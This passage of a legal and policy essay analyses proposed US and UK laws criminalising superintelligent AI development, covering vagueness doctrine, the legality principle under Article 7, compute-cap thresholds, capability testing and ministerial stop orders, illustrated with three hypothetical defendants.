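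Drug analogues are also easier to identify, because a chemist can compare the structure of the new molecule with that of the banned one. Even so, in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to a drug called AET, because scientists could not agree on whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a listed drug, or even on how to decide. In *United States v. Roberts* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about an industrial solvent that the body turns into the banned drug GHB. Most courts have followed *Roberts*, and appeals courts have continued to uphold the Act since *Johnson*.

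This gives supporters of the AI bill some help. If juries can decide whether two molecules are "substantially similar" after hearing chemists disagree, they can probably decide whether an existing model outperforms people. But the drug comparison gives less support to prosecuting someone over an unfinished system, because McFadden's powders existed and the government's chemists could analyze them. The nearest equivalent to a reckless ASI charge would be prosecuting a chemist because a drug he had not yet made might resemble a banned drug that nobody had made.

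### Letting an agency finish the definition

Congress could leave part of the definition of superintelligence to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Touby v. United States* (1991) is the main precedent. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant called Euphoria, which was illegal only because the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily banned it. They argued that Congress could not let the executive branch decide what was a crime.

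The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. Congress can usually delegate decisions to an agency as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Toubys wanted a stricter test for crimes. The Court did not decide whether to require one, because the drug law would pass either test. The law allowed a temporary ban only if it was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of the abuse and the risk to public health. They also had to give 30 days' notice, and the order expired after a year unless they extended it by six months.

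Congress could write a similar law for AI. It might ban superintelligence in general terms but allow prosecutions only after the department had published a list of tests and the score on each that would make a system illegal. Developers would know the rule in advance, and police and prosecutors would have a standard to follow. The department could update the tests as models improved, whereas Congress would update them very slowly, if at all.

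Congress would have difficulty deciding what to tell the department. Drug officials could look at hospital admissions and deaths, but AI officials would have no record of harm from superintelligence. If Congress told them only to list whatever "could lead to" it, they would be free to criminalize almost any kind of computing research. The Supreme Court has been very lenient about delegation. It last struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle in 1935, and it declined to adopt a stricter rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But several justices are uneasy about delegating criminal law. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three of them would have struck down a law that let the Attorney General decide how sex-offender registration applied to people convicted before it passed. A computer scientist whose life's work had been banned would be a more sympathetic challenger than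 a sex offender, so a cautious drafter would copy the safeguards in *Touby*.

Another safeguard could follow S. 2938, under which the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced AI system but Congress has to approve it. This would be slower than letting the department act alone, though it would keep elected legislators responsible for any expansion of the crime.

### Challenging one prosecution or the whole law

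A defendant can argue that a law is too vague as applied to him, or that it is too vague to apply to anyone. The second argument, called a facial challenge, is much more ambitious because success would normally end every prosecution under the provision.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows how the first kind can fail. American activists wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government lists as a terrorist organization, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. A federal statute banned giving such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The Supreme Court accepted that these words might be unclear in some situations but found that they plainly covered what the activists planned. People whose conduct is clearly illegal under a law cannot challenge it as vague because its application to other people's conduct is unclear.

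Under *Hoffman Estates*, a facial challenge could succeed only if the law was vague in all its applications. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court rejected the view that a vague law is valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct, and lower courts are still working out how far that ruling extends. If the offense clearly covers the chief executive, the government would cite his case to defend the whole offense, and challengers would cite *Johnson* in reply.

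The activists in *Humanitarian Law Project* also sued before anyone had charged them. AI developers could do the same if they faced a real threat of prosecution, and with 20 years in prison at stake, they would probably sue as soon as the bill became law. A company's chief executive would be a poor choice of plaintiff, however.

### The three defendants in an American court

Suppose the chief executive, the engineer and the student all work in California, and Congress has passed the bill as introduced.

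Prosecutors might not need the definition of superintelligence to convict the chief executive, because his training run would almost certainly exceed the fixed amount of computation that triggers the pause. If they charged him with attempting to build a superintelligence anyway, his announcement could badly damage a vagueness defense, since someone who tells investors that his machine will outperform every human expert in every field cannot easily complain that "most domains" is unclear. That defense would be strongest if he were charged with recklessness and there were no evidence that he planned to build a superintelligence. The jury would then have to guess what the model might have become, and he could reasonably argue that neither he nor the jury had a usable standard.

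*Johnson* is nearly useless to the engineer because her model already exists, and testers can see whether it breaks into computers by letting it try on a closed network. She could argue that a tool for finding flaws does not have the capacity to hack, and a judge might ask how much human help the tool needed. But that is an ordinary dispute about whether a law covers a particular product. She has a strong complaint that the bill bans useful defensive work, and she would have to take it to Congress.

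The law may cover the student even though she didn't build the agent that runs her experiments. Reason reports that the bill also prohibits possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, even internally. Running the agent could count as deploying it, and a prosecutor might argue that her monthly subscription funds it. The agent designs, trains and tests models by itself, which is close to what most people would mean by automating AI research. A classmate whose program only tries 50 different settings overnight would have a much stronger claim that the law is vague.

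The student could instead ask the court to read the trait narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favor. "The process of artificial intelligence research and development" could mean the whole process, including choosing what to study and interpreting the results, and she does both herself. If a judge accepted that reading, she would go free and the ban would remain in force, but she would have a strong reason not to buy a better agent.

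## Whether the offense would satisfy the legality principle in Britain and Europe

A judge in London, unlike an American judge, could not dismiss the student's case on the ground that the Act was vague. But British courts do apply the legality principle, under which the state may punish people only for breaking a law that existed when they acted and was clear enough to follow.

The legality principle rules out retroactive crimes. If Parliament bans automated AI research in June, a court cannot convict a student for experiments she ran in May. The principle also stops judges from extending a criminal law by analogy. In 1899 Germany's highest criminal court held that tapping electricity without paying was not theft, because the law covered only "things" and electricity was not a thing. The legislature had to pass a new law the following year. Finally, a criminal law must be reasonably certain.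 Whether a law meets this requirement is harder to judge, because no law is perfectly clear.

### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and 45 other countries, expressly forbids only retroactive crimes and penalties. The European Court of Human Rights has read the rest of the legality principle into the article.

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), a Greek court had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of "proselytism", which the statute defined loosely, after he called on the wife of a church cantor to discuss religion. The Strasbourg judges held that Greece had violated his freedom of religion. They found no violation of Article 7, because published Greek decisions had made the offense clear enough. Article 7 requires that people be able to tell what is criminal from the words of the law, with help from the courts' interpretation if they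 need it.

Judges may also develop the law gradually. An English jury convicted a man known as S.W. of raping his wife in 1990, when an old rule still gave husbands some immunity. The Court of Appeal abandoned the rule in 1991. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), the Strasbourg court found no violation, because the change was foreseeable and consistent with the essence of the offense. It also stressed that rape is obviously degrading. That reasoning would help a prosecutor less in an AI case, since leaving a program running overnight is not obviously wrong.

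The most important case for AI developers is *Cantoni v. France* (1996). Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold vitamin C, antiseptics and similar products. French law allowed only pharmacies to sell "medicinal products", and he complained that the definition was so vague that French courts disagreed about it. The Strasbourg court said that general definitions always leave gray areas, that people may have to take legal advice, and that those who run a business should take special care. It found the law clear enough because a good lawyer would have told Cantoni that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

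*Cantoni* therefore sets a low standard, requiring only that the defendant could have found out that his conduct might well be illegal. But Cantoni's lawyer could have read earlier decisions of France's highest court, while the first person charged under an ASI law would have none to consult. This would not by itself defeat the prosecution, because in *Kudrevičius v. Lithuania* (2015), a case about farmers who had blocked roads, the court accepted that every law has to be applied for a first time.

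Some laws do fail the legality test. Jaak Liivik, an Estonian official, gave guarantees to the buyers of the state railway. The Estonian courts convicted him of misusing his office and causing "significant damage", although the damage consisted partly of putting state assets at risk. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the courts had relied on such broad ideas and vague criteria that he could not have foreseen his conviction. This is probably the best precedent for an AI developer, because the state's case against Liivik also relied on damage that had not happened.

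### The English cases

English judges have followed Strasbourg quite closely. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors had failed to notice that a man recovering from a knee operation was seriously ill with an infection, and he died. A jury convicted them of gross negligence manslaughter. The doctors argued that the offense was circular, because it seemed to make negligence a crime if jurors thought it was bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that jurors had to decide how bad the negligence was, which is a question of fact, and that Article 7 did not require absolute certainty.

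After *Misra*, a challenge to the "reasonable person" in clause 8 of the British draft would probably fail. English juries often decide what a reasonable person would have done.

*R v Rimmington* (2005) is more useful to defendants. Anthony Rimmington was accused of sending more than 500 racist letters and packages to people around the country. Harry Goldstein, whose case was heard with his, had put salt in an envelope as a joke for a friend. The salt leaked at a sorting office, where staff feared it was anthrax. Prosecutors charged both men with causing a public nuisance. The House of Lords held that the offense was clear enough, but that earlier courts had stretched it to cover people who harassed one victim after another. A public nuisance has to harm the community as a whole, so Rimmington's letters did not qualify. Goldstein won because the prosecution had not shown that he should have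 expected the salt to escape.

*Rimmington* suggests that the principle would usually help a defendant in an AI case by leading the judge to uphold the offense but refuse to extend it beyond its proper limits.

### What a court can do about an unclear Act

Section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. The Crown Court judge who would try the student could do this, but could not use the Act's other main remedy, a declaration of incompatibility under section 4. A higher court can make that declaration if no compatible interpretation is possible, but the declaration does not invalidate the legislation or overturn a conviction. Ministers and Parliament then decide whether to change the law.

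Parliament usually changes a law that the courts have declared incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, though not always quickly. In December 2004 the House of Lords declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial was incompatible with the Convention. Several of the men remained in detention until Parliament replaced the law the following March.

The student could then take her case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which might order Britain to pay her compensation. International law would require Britain to comply, but the Strasbourg court cannot strike down an Act either. American courts can strike down a vague statute before anyone goes to prison under it, whereas someone convicted under a vague British Act could serve years in prison while the legal argument continued.

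### A crime defined by national security

The British draft defines superintelligence by its outcomes, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The system must be one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of what it can do to the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition avoids the American bill's problem of deciding which humans a machine must outperform, and in how many domains.

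English criminal law already uses the concept of "serious damage" to national security. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for some computer attacks that cause it. But that offense requires the attack to cause the damage or create a significant risk of it. The AI definition requires only that the system "can" cause damage, without specifying how likely this must be or how much human help the system may have.

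The definition could therefore cover modest systems. Under clause 2, an AI system is anything that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify, which would include many spam filters. Suppose a criminal gang builds an adaptive hacking program that can shut down police radios during a riot. It would make the police ineffective for a few hours and might seriously damage national security. The program could meet the definition, which does not mention intelligence, even though few people would call it a superintelligence.

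ControlAI has also supported an amendment to another bill, which would give ministers an emergency "kill switch" for AI. According to ControlAI, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The gang's program would almost certainly not meet that definition. But "upend international stability" is even vaguer than the wording in the draft, and a jury would have little idea how to apply it.

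The draft is clearer about machines that are powerful but safe. The chief executive cannot avoid liability by promising that his superintelligence will always obey the law, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not what it is likely to do.

A developer may have trouble finding out what a system can do. Its power to defeat the armed forces depends partly on how good their defenses are, and much of that information is secret. That power can also change without any change to the system's code. If a police force bought a less secure radio network, a program that had fallen outside the definition might then meet it.

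A court would probably still accept the definition in a clear case. If the chief executive's plans described a system able to take over military networks, he could hardly claim he had no warning. The definition is much less satisfactory for a developer whose system might defeat defenses he is not allowed to know about.

### Who decides what is "material"

The engineer's liability depends largely on whether her work is designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. The definition in clause 13(2) mostly replaces one vague adjective with another, because an improvement is material if "a person with relevant expertise" in testing AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity.

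Suppose her model found 40 of 100 planted software flaws last month and finds 46 this month. One expert might call the increase meaningful, while another might attribute it to chance. Read literally, the clause could be satisfied if a single qualified person thought the increase meaningful. English medical negligence law does almost the opposite, since a doctor is normally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did.

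The starting point for measuring an "increase" in a system's capacity is also unclear. The word suggests a comparison with an earlier version of the same system. But a new model can't do anything when its training begins, so on that reading almost any competent model would show a large increase.

Clause 13(2), which concerns an offense punishable by a fine, also defines "material" only "for the purposes of this section". Clause 7 uses the term without defining it. A court would probably borrow the definition in clause 13, but the drafters have still left the term undefined for an offense that carries a life sentence.

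The student faces a similar problem with "material autonomy", because its definition uses "material" or "materially" two more times. She would have to approve the research before "each material stage" to keep her agent outside the definition. If the agent ran 40 experiments overnight, changing one setting in 38 of them and the structure of the model in the other two, these could count as one material stage, three or 40.

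She has a better argument from the rest of clause 6, which defines an accelerant as an objective. For automated research, that objective is "enabling" AI systems to carry out AI research, whereas hers is to finish her thesis. She could say that the company that built the agent did the enabling and that she is only a customer. A prosecutor would answer that she enabled the agent herself when she gave it her code and told it to begin. Clause 14 adds to the confusion by punishing "activities falling within the description" of an accelerant, because an activity is not an objective. A judge who took seriously the rule against extending crimes could use this confusion to acquit her.

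### Mistakes in the May draft

Besides the mistaken references in clauses 6(5) and 20, several other cross-references in the draft are wrong. The definition of material autonomy applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", the subsection that contains it, but the drafters evidently meant subsection (2). Clauses 18 and 25 refer to an offense under section 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections. Clause 34 refers to section 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", but the definition is in clause 35.

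Some of these mistakes could matter in court. The student's lawyer could argue that clause 18 sets the penalty for an offense that does not exist, leaving the offense in clause 14 without a penalty. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that judges may correct an obvious drafting error if they are sure what Parliament meant, but warned that they may have to read criminal statutes more strictly. A judge would probably still correct clause 18, since clause 14 contains only one offense and nobody could be misled.

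Clause 24 appears to contain another mistake. It gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, but the main offenses are in Parts 2 and 3. An employee who reported an illegal training run might therefore not be immune from prosecution for his own role in it.

It is unclear whether these errors survive in the parliamentary bill. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that follows bills, an MP introducing a bill of this kind has to provide a title and summary but may not have submitted the full text. ControlAI did publish a version on September 7, the day before Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of ASI with the same singular "capability" as Pinsent Masons, which makes a copying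 error less likely. But even if someone changed that noun when revising the May draft, they may not have checked the cross-references.

### Letting ministers complete the crime

Clause 14 prohibits nothing until the Home Secretary makes regulations listing automated AI research as an accelerant. The list of precursor skills also has no legal effect until regulations specify those skills.

In a 2020 advisory opinion for Armenia's Constitutional Court, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a criminal law may refer to rules found elsewhere without breaching Article 7, provided that people can work out what is illegal by reading the two together. Those rules must not extend the crime beyond what the criminal law itself provides.

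Parliament often legislates in this way. Ministers can add drugs to the list in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 if both Houses approve, but they must first consult an expert council. UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), which has since become law, proposed offenses relating to bodies designated for their involvement in "foreign power threat activity". Designation is fairly clear when it applies to organizations, because people can look up whether one is on the list. But the Home Secretary would have to describe a research goal rather than name it, and the description could be as vague as the Act.

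Regulations could make the skills offense much clearer by setting test scores that show the engineer how good her model could become before she risked prosecution. But under clause 13(3), a score is only evidence of a material improvement and is "not conclusive", so she could stay below the limit and still be prosecuted. The draft therefore lets ministers change the crime without giving developers the certainty that might justify that power.

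Parliament would lose much of its control. It can debate and amend each line of a bill but normally has to accept or reject regulations as a whole, and the House of Commons last annulled a set in 1979. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 also lets ministers create offenses by regulation, but it limits the prison sentence to ten years and requires ministers to explain to Parliament why the offenses are needed. A new accelerant would carry a possible life sentence, and ministers would have no similar duty to explain why it was needed or to consult experts.

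The courts offer some protection because they can quash regulations, though not Acts. In 2023 the Home Secretary used regulations to let the police restrict protests that caused "more than minor" disruption, although the Act required "serious" disruption. The High Court ruled the regulations unlawful in 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2025. If a Home Secretary listed translation as a precursor skill, a court could similarly ask whether anyone could reasonably regard better translation as a sign that ASI was near. If the choice were more plausible, judges would probably defer to the government's view of national security.

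New regulations could also criminalize projects already under way. Clause 15 treats someone who continues an illegal activity as committing the offense again each day, and the draft doesn't require notice before a new regulation takes effect. Article 7 would protect the work a researcher did before the change, but not what her AI agent did afterward if she left it running.

The offense would face a stricter test in Germany. Article 103(2) of the country's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a law to define a crime before anyone commits it, and the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a law that defines a crime too vaguely. In 2016 it struck down a criminal provision on beef labeling, with a maximum sentence of one year, because the legislature had left a ministry to decide which breaches of European rules were crimes. In 2020 it upheld a food-safety law that gave the ministry less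 freedom. The compulsory ban on automated research might survive because the draft describes the conduct in some detail, but the power to add any other goal that would make ASI "significantly more likely" probably would not.

### The engineer and the student under *Cantoni*

The engineer is close to the kind of professional the Strasbourg judges had in mind in *Cantoni*. She works for a company with lawyers, she knows what her model can do, and hacking ability is on the list. A law satisfies *Cantoni* more easily when a competent lawyer would see a greater risk of prosecution, so a lawyer's warning that the company ran a real risk would make an Article 7 complaint harder to win.

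Her better defense is that finding a weakness differs from exploiting it. If her model only identifies flaws, a court that treated this as gaining "unauthorised access" would be extending the offense by analogy. But security tools often confirm a flaw by using it to break into a test system. If her model does this without help, the wording probably covers it, and she had fair warning.

The student is further from Cantoni's position. She does not run a business, and an agent that carries out experiments is an ordinary tool in her field. Her university has lawyers, but they could not tell her how many material stages there are in a night of experiments. They could only advise her to approve every change in advance or not to use the agent. A court might well decide that this was enough warning, because *Cantoni* does not require that a lawyer know exactly what the offense covers.

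She would have a stronger case than the engineer under *Liivik*, because prosecutors would need a series of loose terms to connect her thesis to a threat to national security. Even so, a British judge would probably rather read "enabling" narrowly and acquit her than hold that clause 14 violates the Convention. If the judge read the word broadly, she would go to prison, and a later declaration that the law was too vague would not release her.

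## Narrower offenses built on fixed limits and orders

Many of these difficulties would disappear if legislators stopped trying to define superintelligence. They could instead make it a crime to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation, or to continue after a minister had ordered the work to stop. They could keep a separate crime for people who set out to build superintelligence, or leave it out altogether.

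Developers would know what a fixed limit or order forbids. But a clear rule can also forbid something harmless, which makes it harder to justify imprisoning anyone for breaking it.

### A cap on computation

Engineers can estimate beforehand how many calculations, called floating-point operations, it will take to train a model. They work this out from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10^25 in 90 days. A chief executive who approves the budget for such a run can hardly claim that he didn't know its approximate size.

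*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide limit of this kind. Miotti runs ControlAI, yet the British draft contains no such limit.

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at full speed, a cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

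The student would be well below all these limits. If her laptop did 30 trillion operations a second for ten hours, it would perform about 10^18 in total, one ten-thousandth of the amount that requires approval.

| Rule | Status | Operations | What happens above the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 | The company must notify the European Commission and normally take extra safety measures |
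| California's SB 53 | Law | 10^26 | The company must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| S. 2938 | Bill | 10^26 | The company must take part in federal testing before deployment |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Bill | 10^25 | Development stops until safety rules are in force |
| Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | 10^24 | Training is prohibited |

Neither of the two existing laws makes it a crime to exceed the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be high-risk. A filter can be wrong quite often without doing much harm, because the worst result for a harmless model is some paperwork or an inspection. Under the EU Act, a company can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. A limit backed by prison has to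 be much more accurate. Yet the same review finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, and so would cover more models.

Legislators also have to decide which computation to count. The review notes disagreement about whether to include only a model's initial training or also later improvements and the computation it uses to answer questions. A company could stop initial training just below the limit and make the model much more capable afterward, so Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 for later training. They also specify how to count low-precision operations, so that a company cannot treat each one as half an operation. But the cap would still not cover a model that gets better results by working longer on each answer.

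### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows how many it would take if training became three or six times as efficient every year.

| Years from now | Three times a year | Six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
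| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

A limit of 10^25 would stop preventing the ability after about two years at the slower rate and after 15 months at the faster rate. MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24 would still prevent it after three years at the slower rate, but not at the faster one.

Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold improvement a year, taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 percent confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold improvement a year. A sixfold improvement a year is slightly above that range, but the data end before AI systems did much AI research, and the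 rate may have risen since.

Parliament also cannot use a single rate of progress to predict how long its limit will last, because an average hides sudden jumps and differences between large and small models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain appears only in large models and that small ones have improved far more slowly.

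A legislature could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues want to avoid that by also restricting research into more efficient methods. They say they are not enthusiastic about these restrictions and would try to keep them narrow, but they think a cap would fail without them. If the student's agent discovered a better way to train small models, she might be breaking the research rules even though her computer was far too weak to exceed the computation limit.

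### What a clear rule gives up

Under MIRI's proposal, it would be illegal to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training these took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. Anyone can download both models, and neither has caused a global catastrophe. The proposal deliberately sets the limit below them because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and later models will do more with the same computation. That may be a sensible precaution, but someone could clearly and knowingly break the rule by doing something that has already turned out to be safe.

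A ban on developing superintelligence targets conduct that is fairly directly connected with catastrophe, but nobody can say exactly what the ban covers. A cap on computation has a clear scope, but a prosecutor who proves a violation has shown only that the defendant used too much computing power, which is less directly connected with catastrophe. Whenever a legislature replaces a vague description of the danger with something easier to measure, it weakens the vagueness objection but strengthens the remote-harm objection.

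Exemptions can help. The draft treaty would allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if a technical body judged them safe. A hospital could then train a large model on X-rays. But relying on the body's judgment would bring back some of the uncertainty.

Scher and colleagues assume the missing connection to harm. Article II of their draft treats any unauthorized development above the limits as having "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Between governments, this is a reasonable way to avoid endless argument about motives, much as the 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons regardless of their purpose. But it would be a bad rule in a criminal trial. A company whose run went 2 percent over the limit because it had to repeat some work after a power failure would be assumed to have been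 trying to build a superintelligence.

### Testing what a model can do

A limit based on dangerous abilities would be closer to the harm than one based on a count of operations. The law might require a developer to stop and notify the authorities if a model could break into a specified kind of network without help. Scher and colleagues would prefer such limits, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

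The crime would therefore have to be an act the developer committed after learning the result, such as continuing to train the model or hiding the score. The law would also have to require testing at regular intervals, because otherwise a developer could avoid liability by never testing. The chief executive would then have a clear choice between reporting the result and breaking the law. The engineer could keep improving her model until it reached the published score. The student would not commit this offense if her tiny models never reached that score.

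Developers may cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft guards against this by letting inspectors test a system without the developer watching and stopping the developer from keeping the questions. Such secrecy makes sense for an inspection, but people cannot be expected to obey a limit that officials keep secret. A government could publish sample questions and the passing score while keeping the actual questions confidential, as examination boards do.

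### Orders to a named developer

An order avoids much of the trade-off because an official finds a particular project dangerous and tells the developer what to stop before anyone can commit the offense. The developer then has very clear notice, and the reason for stopping is based on the actual work rather than on an average training run of the same size.

The British draft provides for two kinds of order. Under clause 26, the Home Secretary may issue a suspension notice after reasonably concluding that a developer has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to ASI. The notice must state its grounds and identify the activity or equipment concerned. It has no maximum duration, and the clause does not require the Home Secretary to consider whether a milder measure would work.

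An emergency direction under clause 29 doesn't require any breach of the law. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a system's precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary. The direction must set out the evidence or assessment behind it. To renew it after six months, the Home Secretary must review it and give Parliament reasons. These stronger safeguards apply only to emergency directions, which is strange because the Home Secretary could use a suspension notice to stop the same work for longer.

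American legislators have proposed similar powers. The Sanders and Casar bill would require firms to submit plans before development, according to Roll Call. This would give officials a chance to object before training began. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could also order a dangerous system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would enforce orders with civil penalties instead of prison. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it off, depending on the threat. A company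 that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face civil penalties of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI systems, that is almost 15 times its daily revenue from them. A much larger company might decide it could afford the penalties for a few weeks, which is one reason to keep prison available as a punishment.

The bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A dollar threshold loosens over time, because the same money buys more computation as chips get cheaper. A company could stay below it with a larger training run each year, and better methods would also let it get more from the same computation.

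Orders work only if officials know about a project in time. They would probably know about the chief executive's run, since he announced it, but a company working in secret would never receive an order. Inspections and registers of computing power would help officials find such companies, so a system of orders still needs a few general duties, with penalties for concealment. Officials could also use orders to punish a company they disliked. A judge could review their reasons, but perhaps only after the company had lost several months.

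### Two years for defiance, life for the vaguer crime

Under clause 30 of the British draft, disobeying either kind of order without a reasonable excuse carries at most two years in prison, compared with life for the offenses in clauses 7 and 14.

Suppose the Home Secretary writes to the chief executive, explains the evidence that his model can attack military networks, and orders him to stop training it. He reads the letter and continues the training. If prosecutors charge him only with defying the order, his maximum sentence is two years. The student, who has received no letter and may not know what a "material stage" is, could be sentenced to life in prison.

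This ranking is defensible partly because a development offense has to allow for the worst imaginable case, while clause 30 also covers minor disobedience, such as failing to give an inspector a document. Two years is also the maximum in Britain for ignoring a workplace safety inspector's order to stop dangerous work. Prosecutors could charge the chief executive under clause 7 as well, and the letter would help them because clause 8(4) requires the court to consider whether he failed to act on warnings.

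That last point is a good reason to treat the order as evidence of a more serious crime, but it does not explain why the student faces a higher maximum penalty than someone who defies an order. The worst cases do not explain it either, because they are just as frightening for defying an emergency direction as for automated research. The drafters seem to have set the penalties according to the subject of each offense, with too little regard for how clearly the offender knew he was doing wrong.

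Simply raising the maximum in clause 30 would create a different problem, because the Home Secretary might be mistaken and neither clause 26 nor clause 29 provides an appeal. A developer could ask the High Court to review the order, but waiting to challenge it at a criminal trial might be risky. In *R v Wicks* (1998), the House of Lords held that a man prosecuted for ignoring a council's planning notice could not defend himself by arguing that the council had acted in bad faith, because he should have challenged the notice earlier.

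Parliament could allow a quick appeal to a judge and reserve a longer sentence for defying an order the judge had confirmed. Serious crime prevention orders are a precedent. Judges make them to restrict people involved in serious crime, and a breach carries up to five years in prison. Failing to hand over a document could keep a lower maximum. Clause 14 could then become an offense punishable by a fine, with prison available if the researcher ignored a confirmed order to stop. This arrangement would be much easier to defend than the present one, though it would deter people who expected never to receive an order somewhat less.

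### Is breaking the rule wrong enough?

Philosophers call conduct *malum prohibitum* when it is wrong only because the law prohibits it, unlike assault, which is wrong whatever the law says. Driving on the right, for example, is acceptable in France but dangerous in Britain. If using 1.1 × 10^25 operations when the limit is 10^25 is wrong at all, it is wrong for a similar reason.

Husak doubts that such conduct usually meets his requirement that a crime be wrongful, because he does not think disobeying the state is automatically wrong. If it were, legislators could satisfy the requirement just by passing a law, so the requirement would not restrain them.

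Duff replies that a rule can settle what a real but imprecise duty requires, as a speed limit does for the duty to drive safely. A driver who thinks she is skilled enough to ignore the limit shows what Duff calls a kind of civic arrogance, because she claims a freedom she expects others to give up. Husak accepts that such an argument may justify some rules, but doubts that it can justify anything like the number of regulatory crimes that now exist.

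The chief executive fits Duff's account well. He already had a duty not to expose other people to grave danger, and since nobody knows how large a training run is safe, Parliament has to set a limit. If he knowingly exceeds it because he trusts his own judgment, he is deciding for everyone how large a run is safe. The company that exceeded the limit by 2 percent after a power failure has shown no arrogance and should at most pay a fine.

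The engineer who teaches a model to find flaws would not break a computation limit unless she used far more chips than her job probably requires. The student who falls asleep before approving experiment 23 could break a rule requiring her to approve each stage of automated research, and Duff might say that the rule settles what careful research involves. But he and Marshall expected many offenses of this kind to be minor. Even if the student's lapse counts as arrogance, it would not justify prison.

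Breaking a technical rule can already bring a long prison sentence. In the United States, willfully exporting goods without a required license can bring up to 20 years in prison, and whether an AI chip needs a license depends partly on whether its performance exceeds a fixed number. Supporters of the American bill can fairly cite this law. But "willfully" generally requires proof that the exporter knew his conduct was unlawful. If a computation cap had a similar requirement, prison could be justified for someone who knowingly broke it, especially by a wide margin or in secret.

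### Who should face prison, and for how long?

If a law limits prison to intentional acts, legislators have to say what the offender must intend. If he must intend to build a superintelligence, an engineer or student without that aim goes free, while a chief executive who announces that aim may be convicted on the basis of his announcement. A rival executive who does the same work but calls his machine "an advanced assistant" will probably escape. If the offender need only intend to exceed a published limit, both executives are guilty, and the prosecutor can prove their intent from their budgets. Requiring intent is therefore more useful when it applies to a clear limit than when it applies to superintelligence itself.

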